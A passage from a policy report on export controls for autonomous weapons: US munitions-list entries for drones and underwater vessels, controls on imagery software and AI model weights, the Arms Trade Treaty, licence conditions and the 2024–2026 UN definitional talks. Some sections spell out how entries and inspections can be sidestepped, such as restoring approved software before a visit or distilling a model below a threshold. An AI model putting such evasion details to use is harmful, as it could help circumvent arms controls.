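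The same January 2025 rule took the opposite approach to underwater vessels. It added an entry for uncrewed, untethered vessels that weigh more than 3,000 lb (about 1,360 kg). The vessels must also be designed to operate "without human interaction" for more than 24 hours or more than 70 nautical miles, according to the State Department's *New ITAR 126.9(u) license exemption for uncrewed underwater vessels (UUVs)* (2025). According to a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, *New U.S. Export Controls on Large UUVs to Impact Natural Resource and* (2025), features that prevent a vessel's recovery can also bring it under the entry.

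No other entry discussed here gives a figure for how long a machine can operate without people. A vehicle travelling at about 2.9 knots reaches the 70-nautical-mile and 24-hour limits at the same time. A faster one, such as a survey vehicle that cruises at 4 knots, crosses the distance limit first, after 17.5 hours, while a slower one crosses the time limit first.

The number is easier to apply than "swarming", but the word "interaction" is a weak point. A designer could make the vehicle surface every 20 hours and wait for someone to press a button. Whether the entry would still cover the vehicle depends on whether officials consider the pause part of the design or a setting the buyer can turn off. The distance limit has the same problem, since a designer could make the vehicle stop every 60 miles.

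Baker Botts pointed out that the entry would also cover civil vehicles used for oil and gas work, undersea infrastructure and ocean research. The State Department kept the entry in its final rule that August. It declined to make several changes that exporters had requested to the wider rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025), but created a licence exemption for underwater vessels. The department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that some of the vessels gave a critical military or intelligence advantage and were also "highly suitable for scientific research and specific commercial operations".

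The exemption took effect on 15 September 2025, the same day as the entry. According to PolicyRisk's *State Department Rewrites Munitions List, Including Underwater Drone Rules* (2025), a regulation tracker's summary, the exemption lets operators temporarily take vessels of up to 8,000 lb abroad for specified civil uses, but not transfer ownership or control to a foreign person. An American survey company can therefore use its own vehicle off another country's coast more easily than it can sell the vehicle to that country.

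A year later the department also narrowed the entry with a rule issued on 18 September 2026 and effective 19 October, according to a later notice posted with the law firm commentary by Wise, Leonard and Schlegel (2025), *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR*. The department has proposed a wider revision of the Munitions List, with comments due by 30 November 2026.

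An exemption for particular uses can narrow an entry that covers too much, and this one did so without changing the definition of the vessel. The department needed the exemption because a vessel that can operate for hours without human interaction is as useful to an oceanographer as to a navy, so measuring those hours precisely did not distinguish oceanographic uses from naval ones.

### Software as technical data, and software as an item

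Officials can put a program on a control list either by treating it as information about a machine that is already listed or by giving it its own entry.

The Munitions List mostly controls software through the listed items it relates to. Each category ends with a paragraph on technical data "directly related" to the items above it, and the State Department's definition of technical data includes software. In 2016 the department proposed a separate paragraph in Category VIII for certain aircraft software. According to the Federal Register, it dropped the proposal after a commenter pointed out that the technical data paragraph already covered algorithms and software.

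Under this approach, a program's status depends on its connection to hardware. Code written to aim the weapons of a listed armed drone is technical data for that drone. A general program for recognising vehicles in video, sold to traffic planners, has no such connection, even if a drone maker later buys a copy. The approach spares officials from defining AI, but it works poorly when the most important part of a weapon is a program written for another purpose.

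Category XI, on military electronics, lists some software explicitly. Paragraph (b) covers systems, equipment "or software" specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyse and produce information from the electromagnetic spectrum. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) records the history of this wording. The department rewrote the paragraph in 2014, then realised that exporters might read it to exclude intelligence-analytics software. In July 2015 it temporarily restored the broader meaning until December of that year, and it has kept extending the measure since. The latest extension, from August 2026, runs to 30 August 2028, when "or software" will drop out unless the department acts again.

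Visible light is part of the electromagnetic spectrum, so this paragraph, read literally, could cover a program that searches aerial images for tanks. The main limit on its scope is the phrase "specially designed for intelligence purposes", which depends on why the developer wrote the program. A program doing the same analysis to guide a weapon might have a different purpose, and officials would have to look for it in another category. After 11 years of temporary extensions, the department still has not settled on permanent wording for a type of software it clearly wants to control.

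A government can also list the hardware that runs the program. China lists autopilots "specially designed for unmanned aircraft", according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). A customs officer can find an autopilot in a shipment, but hobbyists and companies have long shared free autopilot programs that run on ordinary circuit boards.

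### How an update changes a weapon after export

Suppose a manufacturer exports an armed drone that follows a target only after its pilot has marked it. The drone has a camera, a processor and a connection between the processor and the weapon. The buyer later receives a new recognition model and a few changed settings, which let the drone pick its own targets from the video with no change to its hardware.

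The file can be small. A recognition model with 25 million parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 50 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, and can be sent over a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about 40 seconds.

If an American company sends a foreign buyer a file of technical data for a Munitions List item, US law treats the transfer itself as an export that needs approval. Helping a foreign buyer modify a listed weapon is a "defence service", which also needs approval.

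The gap arises when nobody in the United States takes part in the change. The buyer's engineers can train a model on video from its drones, or a company in a third country can supply one. The manufacturer may also have installed the function before delivery and switched it off, in which case the buyer only has to work out how to turn it on. The original licence can forbid such changes, but officials would have to inspect the drone's software to discover one, and the buyer could restore the old version before they arrived.

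Physical upgrades leave more evidence than software changes. A buyer that wants to double a drone's payload needs stronger wings, a larger engine and test flights, which other governments might notice. Classifying a drone by its software at the time of export therefore reveals less about its later capabilities than classifying it by its airframe.

### The 2020 control on imagery software

The Commerce Department first tried to list AI software for analysing images in January 2020. Its Bureau of Industry and Security used a type of temporary entry reserved for unlisted items that may give a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporters needed a licence to send the software anywhere except Canada.

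The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to analyse satellite and aerial imagery or three-dimensional scans automatically. A program had to do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples of what to find and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
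3. Train the network on them.
4. Use the trained network to find the same kind of object in new imagery.

This description of an AI program was unusually exact, and a competent engineer with the manual could have checked each element. The exactness also made the entry easy to avoid. A program that took typed commands had no graphical interface, so the entry did not cover it, even though it could train the same network on the same pictures. An analyst could also avoid the entry by using one program to prepare the examples and another to train on them.

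The control covered the software used to make a recognition model. Someone who trained a model with listed software and exported only the model was not exporting that software, even though the model is the part a weapon would carry.

Entries of this kind expire after a year unless the bureau extends them. The bureau extended this one in January 2021 and again in January 2022, while the US government sought agreement from other supplier states. The second extension ran to January 2023. A further extension would have required the bureau's head to find that it served national security or foreign policy, and the control appears to have lapsed instead. The Wassenaar states did not adopt a matching entry. For three years, American companies needed a licence for software that competitors in Europe or Israel could sell under their countries' ordinary rules.

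### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the bureau tried a different test, based on the computation used to train a model. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry for the weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The rule left out models with publicly available weights, and companies from the United States and a group of close allies could use an exception.

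The attraction of the test is that a developer can calculate the figure. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training operations as:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above it. Officials can apply the threshold without deciding whether the model is intelligent, dangerous or military.

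Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that it "has never been enforced". The new rule restricts advanced chips and overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies, so the bureau still regulates computing power but has dropped the test on models trained with it.

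The threshold would probably have become less effective over time, because it counts the operations a developer used, not how efficiently they were used. If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁶ would need 5 × 10²⁵, and the company could export its weights without a licence under that entry.

The bureau could have lowered the threshold, much as it has raised the endurance threshold for civil drones, but a lower number would also have covered older, weaker models that had used computing power less efficiently. A licensing officer would also have to rely on the developer's records to check the figure, because a copy of the weights shows how many parameters a model has but not how much text it was trained on.

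The threshold had even less to do with weapons. Consider a recognition model that needs 80 billion operations to process one picture. Training takes roughly three times as much for each picture, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the developer trains it on a million pictures and goes through them 100 times, the total is:

**3 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ × 100 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations**

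That is about one four-millionth of the threshold. A small drone can carry this kind of model, while the models the rule covered run in data centres. A large model could help an army plan operations or write targeting software, so its export may matter for other reasons. But a government will not find the programs inside attack drones by looking for the largest training runs.

### Four tests for a workable entry

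The record of these entries suggests four tests for any future entry. The tests do not address whether autonomy in weapons is acceptable, which is a question for the law on targeting and human control.

An exporter can measure a drone's weight, range and hours without human interaction before export. Behaviour is harder to measure because it may appear only in certain conditions. If a drone selects a target by itself in one situation out of 1,000, a tester needs to try about 3,000 independent situations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (the chance after *n* situations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ). The tester also has to guess which situations to include. A developer can state what it designed a program to do, but for a trained model that statement may not cover everything the model does.

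**The property is hard to reverse.** An exporter should not be able to remove it to get a licence, and a buyer should not be able to restore it cheaply. The weight criterion in the underwater entry meets this test because a software change cannot make a two-tonne vessel lighter, but the entry's rule on human interaction is easier to get around. No one can change how much computing was used to train a model. However, a buyer can use that model's answers to train a smaller one, which transfers some of its abilities to a model below the control threshold.

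Civil demand for the same capabilities has been the most common reason for retreating from these controls. It forced a rewrite of the swarming entry in 2018 and an exemption for underwater vehicles in 2025. The threat-adaptive paragraph has held up better because few civil operators expect to come under fire.

**A licensing officer can check the property.** An officer usually has many cases to decide and works from an application, a specification and perhaps a test report. Some properties that a laboratory can measure can't be checked this way. An officer can compare a drone's claimed range with its fuel capacity, but has no similar way to check a claim that a flight controller does not adapt to threats.

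| Entry | Measurable before export | Hard to reverse | Distinct from civil use | Checkable by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat-adaptive flight control** | Partly | No | Mostly | With difficulty |
| **Swarming** | Partly | No | Less so each year | With difficulty |
| **Large underwater vehicles** | Yes | Weight only | No | Mostly |
| **Imagery software (2020)** | Yes | No | Partly | From the manual |
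| **Model weights (2025)** | Yes | Mostly | No | Only from company records |

The ratings are judgements, and a government with more technical staff could improve those in the last column. It could require manufacturers to hand over source code, run standard tests in a simulator, or seal the software so that a drone accepts only updates they have signed. Signed updates would also help with the second test, but only if the buyer cannot replace the processor, which is usually possible in a cheap drone with an ordinary commercial computer.

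Drafters may do better to list the hardware that connects a program to a weapon. Category VIII already covers fire control computers, armaments control processors and the units that link an aircraft to its weapons. On a large armed drone, a program that selects targets has to act through such equipment. The equipment has little civil use, and an officer can identify it from a parts list. Such an entry could help officials decide when to ask whether a person or the software gives the order to fire, though the entry itself would not show this. It would be less useful for a small one-way attack drone, in which the link between the computer and the warhead may be a simple electrical switch.

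## Judging the buyer and the use instead of the machine

Officials have to consider who will receive a drone, for what purpose, and how that recipient has behaved before, because they can't tell from a list of hardware whether the buyer's crews will let the drone's computer fire its weapons. They may then approve an armed drone for one air force and refuse the identical aircraft to another. They also don't need an agreed definition of autonomy, because they can treat a drone's autonomy as one more fact about the sale.

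Few international arrangements judge exports by the buyer and the use. *Armed and dangerous?* (Grand-Clément, 2024), a summary of three UN webinars on drones, found that most make only "a very tenuous link between export and use". The Arms Trade Treaty is the notable exception.

### The Arms Trade Treaty in steps

Under *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), a government that receives an application to export arms has to answer a series of questions:

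1. **Does the treaty cover the item?** Article 2 lists battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Articles 3 and 4 add the munitions that these weapons fire, launch or deliver, and parts exported in a form that allows someone to assemble the weapons.
2. **Does Article 6 prohibit the transfer?** It does if the transfer would break a UN arms embargo or another of the state's treaty obligations. It also does if the government knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the recipient would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.
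3. **What harm could follow?** Under Article 7, the government assesses whether the arms would undermine peace and security. It also assesses whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime.
4. **Can the two governments reduce the risk?** The treaty suggests confidence-building measures and joint programmes.
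5. **Is there still an "overriding risk"?** If so, the government must refuse.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) does not define "overriding" risk. A government could read the word as permission to weigh the danger against the benefits of the sale, so two careful governments might assess the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. EU law, by contrast, requires member states to refuse exports at a "clear risk", according to an EU official's presentation summarised in the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026).

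Officials applying Article 7 can take account of autonomy even though the article doesn't mention it. If a munition often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones and the buyer is fighting in a city, an official has good reason to expect unlawful attacks. Such evidence is harder to find for a new targeting program. The EU official described an assessment based on the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and foreseeable developments. An army's record shows how its soldiers have made decisions, but reveals little about how reliably new software will recognise a target.

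The treaty requires less of governments once they have approved an export. If an exporter learns something new, such as that the buyer has installed software that selects targets, Article 7(7) only "encouraged" it to reassess the licence. Control Arms (2026) argued, using arms transfers to Sudan as its example, that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this paragraph. That wording is hard to read as a firm duty, but a licence with no end date never comes up for renewal, when officials would most naturally review the buyer again.

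### Whether the treaty covers autonomous weapons

The treaty's text does not mention drones or autonomy. Its minimum definitions come from the December 2014 version of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, so lawyers look to the Register to determine whether the treaty covers drones and autonomous weapons.

Stohl and Dick (2018) argue in *The Arms Trade Treaty and Drones* that the treaty covers armed drones implicitly. In 2013 the Register's expert group noted that the categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters already included uncrewed aircraft. On that view, the explicit wording added to the Register in 2016 only confirmed what the treaty's minimum scope already included. Some parties, namely Italy, Belgium and Slovakia, have also acted as if the treaty covered uncrewed aircraft by listing them in their early reports under it.

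Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2018) extend the argument to robotic weapons, saying that the treaty is clearly meant to regulate a broad range of conventional arms. *Futureproofing*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that many negotiators gave assurances that their governments would interpret the treaty's scope broadly.

One argument against this is that an earlier expert group said in 2006 that the combat aircraft category covered uncrewed versions of combat aircraft "but not specially designed UAVs". A loitering munition designed from scratch is not a version of any crewed aircraft, so by that account it falls outside the category. Another is that negotiators' private assurances do not bind their governments.

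There is a strong argument that the treaty covers an autonomous version of a listed weapon. In March 2026 Britain told the treaty's working group that the Register's latest experts had reaffirmed that both crewed and uncrewed systems count if they meet a category's definition. That argument does not extend to a weapon that meets none of the definitions, such as a short-range loitering munition. Article 3 might still cover the munition if a listed helicopter or armoured vehicle launches it. If the same munition is sold to infantry, who launch it from its own tube, the case for coverage would need a different argument, perhaps that it is a light weapon.

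Software is harder to bring within the treaty. Bolton and Zwijnenburg note that the treaty has no provisions on transfers of technology. Article 4 concerns components that provide "the capability to assemble" a weapon. A program sent after delivery fits this wording poorly because it gives a new ability to a weapon that the buyer has already assembled. A government could still call a targeting program a component, and Holtom (2021) quotes legal commentators who think states potentially have broad discretion in interpreting the article.

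Practice is also uneven. According to Control Arms, only 53 parties, fewer than half, regulate parts and components, and most of these belong to the EU or the Wassenaar Arrangement. The treaty's duty to prevent diversion to unauthorised users applies only to the complete weapons in Article 2.

In 2026 some delegates proposed an informal technical group on the treaty's scope. Others objected that it would cost money and duplicate existing work, and the working group's chair recommended only further discussion. Any agreement would still leave out several major drone exporters, since the United States, Turkey, Israel and Iran are not parties.

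### The 2016 joint declaration on armed drones

The United States tried to set standards specifically for armed drones. On 5 October 2016, the State Department published a one-page declaration on the export and use of armed or "strike-enabled" drones, which include those fitted with equipment for delivering weapons. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reports that 44 countries supported it that day and 48 by the end of the month. UNIDIR's *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (December 2017) reprints the text and lists 53 signatories as of August 2017.

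The signatories accepted five principles:

- International law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to the use of armed drones.
- Exports should be in line with existing arms control and disarmament norms.
- Exporters should follow the principles of existing control regimes and consider how well the buyer has kept its international commitments.
- States should report exports voluntarily, with due regard to national security.
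- States should continue to discuss how to transfer and use these drones responsibly.

None of the principles concerns how a drone selects its targets.

Britain, Germany and Australia signed the joint declaration on armed drones, but France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China did not, according to VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones*. Stohl and Dick name ten countries that observers believed had carried out lethal drone strikes by 2018. Only four of them (Iraq, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States) are among the 53 signatories.

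The signatories had planned to meet in early 2017 to discuss detailed standards. They postponed the meeting until June while waiting to learn whether the new Trump administration supported the effort, according to Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones*. That March, 113 senior posts at the State Department still had no nominee. Just Security, a US law and policy forum, later reported that a small group led by the United States was drafting more detailed standards. Stohl and Dick found in 2018 that this work had stalled, and Grand-Clément described the initiative as stalled in 2024.

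Vacant posts can explain a delay of months, but not years. UNIDIR describes more lasting problems. The declaration did not define "responsible" use and set up no monitoring. Some governments saw it as a text that like-minded countries had agreed on without them, and some thought it focused on exports and ignored drone strikes on other countries' territory.

Critics also disagreed about how to improve the declaration. Lin-Greenberg (2016), in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, argued that the declaration needed every major supplier to join, because buyers who failed its tests would turn to China or Israel, as Jordan reportedly already had. Rachel Stohl thought its standards were too low. Stricter standards would have met her objection but would probably have made the missing suppliers even less likely to join.

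In PAX's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (October 2025), 19 organisations called on a UN General Assembly committee to start work on binding standards for armed drones.

### What the United States requires of buyers

The United States already had its own policy, from February 2015, which required governments that bought American military drones to agree to principles for their use. Buyers had to follow international law and use force only with a lawful basis, such as self-defence. They could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, and were to train operators, as appropriate, to reduce unintended harm. The policy did not require a person to approve each attack.

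The Arms Export Control Act sets other conditions, including the rule on US consent to retransfers. It limits buyers' use of American weapons, chiefly to legitimate self-defence and internal security, and requires the US government to monitor how buyers use and protect the weapons. The Defense Department monitors government-to-government sales, and the State Department monitors commercial ones. The Stimson Center notes that, for Category I drones, the MTCR guidelines also make the exporting government itself responsible for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use.

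The September 2025 decision to review large drones as if they were crewed fighters did not amend the act, so its limits on use and retransfer and its monitoring requirements remain. The 2015 principles were executive policy, which a president can change without Congress. The Washington Institute welcomed the decision but noted that it lacked clear principles on which drones the United States would export and to whom. It called for strict non-proliferation terms with each buyer and robust oversight.

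Monitoring is difficult even with a cooperative buyer. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on weapons in Ukraine that required enhanced monitoring, including missiles and attack drones. American and Ukrainian officials had not kept up the required serial-number inventories for about $1.0 billion worth of them, or 59% of the total value. The report did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and inventories are hard to keep during a war. Checking what software a weapon runs is much harder than counting serial numbers.

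### End-use controls on unlisted goods

All these conditions apply to complete weapons that already need approval. End-use controls, often called catch-all controls, also apply to ordinary unlisted products.

Controls based on the buyer and the use take effect in two ways. A government can notify an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, or the exporter can learn something about the sale that means it needs one. Under US rules, for example, an exporter needs a licence for any item under Commerce Department jurisdiction if it knows that a buyer in certain countries will use the item in a drone that can fly 300 km. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs. EU law has a similar control on unlisted goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo. The August 2026 US rule also uses controls of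 this kind to keep civil drones from certain foreign militaries.

The method suits drone parts because the same motor or processor can go into a crop sprayer or an attack drone. But it depends on the seller finding out who the final user is. A chip maker typically sells to a distributor, which may sell to a trading company in another country, which ships the chips to a weapons factory. Each company knows its own customer, but only the last may know what the chips are for.

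### Western parts in Russian weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian military systems used in Ukraine, including cruise missiles and the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. The study found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, more than two-thirds of them from US companies. At least 80 of these kinds were subject to US export controls.

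On those figures, as many as 370 of the 450 parts, or 82%, may not have needed a licence based on their technical characteristics. Only a control based on the buyer or the use could have stopped their sale. Russia had acquired some of the parts years earlier, before the 2022 controls, so the study is better evidence of what lists leave out than of how well the newer controls work.

In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, reported that Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine contained components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. By then Iran had been under heavy US sanctions for decades.

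In January 2024, the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions published a more direct test of the post-2022 controls. They estimated that Russia had imported $8.8 billion of goods important to its weapons production in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the full-scale sanctions. The drop in quantity may have been larger, because smugglers and intermediaries charge more, but Russia could clearly still buy what it needed.

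Governments responded partly by returning to lists. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list, eventually 50 customs codes long, of goods that Russia's weapons makers most wanted. The United States also restricted the supply of certain low-technology parts to Iran because they had turned up in Iranian drones. A customs officer can check a code without knowing the buyer's intentions, but the same codes cover large amounts of ordinary trade.

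Drones are especially difficult to trace. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) told the Arms Trade Treaty's parties in August that a firearm has a serial number and a component with a lasting identity, while a drone may have neither. A drone's owner can replace the airframe, camera, processor and software one at a time, with parts bought legally in several countries.

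### Whether a licence could require human approval

A licence or sales agreement can include conditions on autonomy if the buyer accepts them. One clause could require an operator to approve every attack. Another could prohibit any later software that lets the weapon select its own targets, whoever writes it. Under the MTCR guidelines, exporting governments already ask some buyers to promise not to modify an item without consent, so a ban on upgrades would have a precedent. Governments rarely publish licence conditions, so it is hard to know whether any already include such clauses.

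A clause requiring operator approval for attacks would need careful wording, because a Harpy crew chooses the search area and the type of radar before launch and could claim to have approved every attack that follows. To be useful, the clause would have to require approval of a particular target and set how long the approval lasts. It would also have to specify whether software may finish an attack if the radio link fails after the operator has marked the target. A clause that did not allow this would prohibit the terminal guidance that many small attack drones now use.

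A supplier could try to check compliance in several ways:

| Check | What it could show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed software** | The drone has run only programs that the supplier approved | The buyer replaces the computer |
| **Attack logs** | An operator sent a command before each attack | The log doesn't show how carefully the operator looked, and the buyer may keep it secret |
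| **Inspections** | The installed software matches the approved version that day | The buyer restores the approved version before the visit |
| **Operation by the supplier** | The supplier knows who gave each order | The buyer may not accept foreign control in a war |

The Stimson Center recommended in 2015 that US "anti-tamper" licence conditions should rely less on hardware and more on software where possible. It also suggested selling drone services, so that the customer benefits from a large drone while the United States keeps jurisdiction and control. Selling services could work well for surveillance. For armed missions, it would give the supplier the best view of who approves attacks, but would also make the supplier a participant in them.

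Inspections need not cover every weapon. Suppose a buyer has 100 munitions and has secretly altered 10 of them. If inspectors choose *n* at random and can always recognise an altered one, their chance of finding at least one is:

**P = 1 − C(90, n) / C(100, n)**

Here C(90, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* munitions from the 90 unaltered ones, and C(100, n) is the number of ways to choose them from the whole stock. Checking 10 munitions gives a 67% chance of finding at least one altered munition, and checking 25 gives about 95%. Those odds apply only if the buyer doesn't know which munitions the inspectors will choose and can't restore the old software in time.

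One-way weapons are the hardest to check because the attack destroys the weapon's computer, so a log survives only if the weapon has already transmitted it. Jamming can block that transmission, and it is also the main reason a buyer would want the weapon to continue without an operator.

### Discretion before the sale and access after it

Officials who judge the buyer and the use can respond to facts that nobody foresaw when drafting the control list. They can refuse a munition that flies only 10 km, approve a large drone for a government they trust, or reconsider when a buyer goes to war. They also don't have to raise a threshold whenever batteries improve.

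The drawback is that the decision depends on who makes it. Delegates told the treaty's working group that there is no standard approach to risk assessment. South Africa decides at the political level, and Chile uses a commission that combines defence, foreign policy, legal and industry views. Outsiders also have limited means to compare the results because, according to Control Arms, governments withhold 31% of their annual reports under the treaty from the public.

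Once a weapon has left the country, the supplier depends on the buyer for access to it. Chile acknowledged that its checks after shipment are limited and that it relies on diplomacy and the buyer's assurances. A supplier that discovers a breach can seldom take the weapon back, but it can withhold the next delivery. In 1982, for example, the United States suspended shipments of cluster munitions to Israel after Israel used them in Lebanon.

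A supplier's threat to cut off a buyer that breaks its promises is more effective for some weapons than for others. An air force that flies MQ-9s needs spare parts, munitions and technical support for years, so it has a reason to keep its promises. An army that has already received several thousand cheap munitions may need nothing more from the supplier until it has fired them.

Officials can also set conditions only through a licence, and in most cases the exporter applies for one because an item is on a list. If a targeting program is not on a list and its seller has no reason to suspect a military use, no official will review the buyer or set any terms.

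## How governments define autonomous weapons, and what export lists can teach them

An export official has to classify a weapon before it leaves the country. Diplomats and military lawyers who work on autonomous weapons are mostly concerned with how armies later use them, so they define these weapons by what happens in an attack. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a UN expert group have each written a definition, and none of them mentions range, payload, speed or endurance.

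### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in its weapons. The January 2023 version, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator".

The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The two categories differ in whether a person or the weapon selects the target, so a missile that steers itself for an hour towards a bridge is semi-autonomous if a planner chose the bridge.

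The two definitions overlap because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what someone intends it to do. A loitering munition that can select and attack targets by itself, but whose crew has orders to approve every target, seems to meet both.

The directive permits autonomous weapons under conditions that include rigorous verification, realistic testing and legal review, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war.

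### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC starts from a broader definition, reprinted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*. The definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting. Many air defence systems already in service meet it.

The ICRC does not want to ban everything it has defined. Since May 2021 it has proposed two bans, with limits on all other autonomous weapons. The bans would cover:

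- weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain
- weapons that people design or use to attack human beings.

Armies could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the attack. The targets would be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, in places without civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time.

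A broad definition does little harm in a scheme like this, because a weapon that meets it may still be lawful. A broad entry on an export list, however, immediately leads to more licence applications.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems spent 30 days of formal meetings on a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair revised after each round.

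The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post also by Sari, gives the agreed wording. A system is a lethal autonomous weapon if:

- it combines one or more weapons with "technological components operating together"
- it is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target"
- the engagement results in loss of life
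- nobody who operates the system intervenes.

The group calls this a characterisation rather than a definition. Its verbs changed repeatedly, as Sari's paper records:

| Version | What the system does without a human |
|---|---|
| **August 2024** | Identifies, selects and engages a target, or supports those tasks |
| **November 2024** | Identifies "and/or" selects, and engages |
| **May 2025** | Selects and engages |
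| **December 2025 and June 2026** | Identifies, selects and engages |
| **September 2026** | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) considered the November 2024 version similar to the Pentagon's definition. The later return to "and" could narrow the scope, because a weapon must now do all three things by itself. How much depends on what "identify" means, and the group never agreed on that. Sari finds at least five uses of the word in the talks, ranging from noticing an object with a sensor to judging that the object is a lawful target.

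Similar arguments about "select" could exclude weapons that most people would call autonomous. The Phalanx is a naval gun that fires on incoming missiles without approval for each shot. In 2018 Britain told the group that the gun can detect targets within set parameters but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

Negotiators also had to decide how much a person could determine in advance before a weapon stopped being autonomous. In the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. Some delegations feared that this would cover homing missiles already in service. The June 2026 draft therefore excluded a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets".

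The final report left out some earlier material. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed missing topics, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. The December draft had covered both. These provisions came closest to addressing the problem of software updates after delivery, which export officials have not solved either.

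In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch expressed disappointment with the report but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Its supporters first settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements instead of a protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30, "negotiate" had become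 "elaborate", and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said informally. But JURIST, a legal news service, reports the same result in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted.

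The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to go elsewhere. South Africa and South Korea had warned in September that a separate process could divide states further and might not include the main military powers.

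In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a government risks little by supporting one. Fewer states have committed to a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument, though JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

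### Where the main governments stand

Most governments in the talks accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it is enough.

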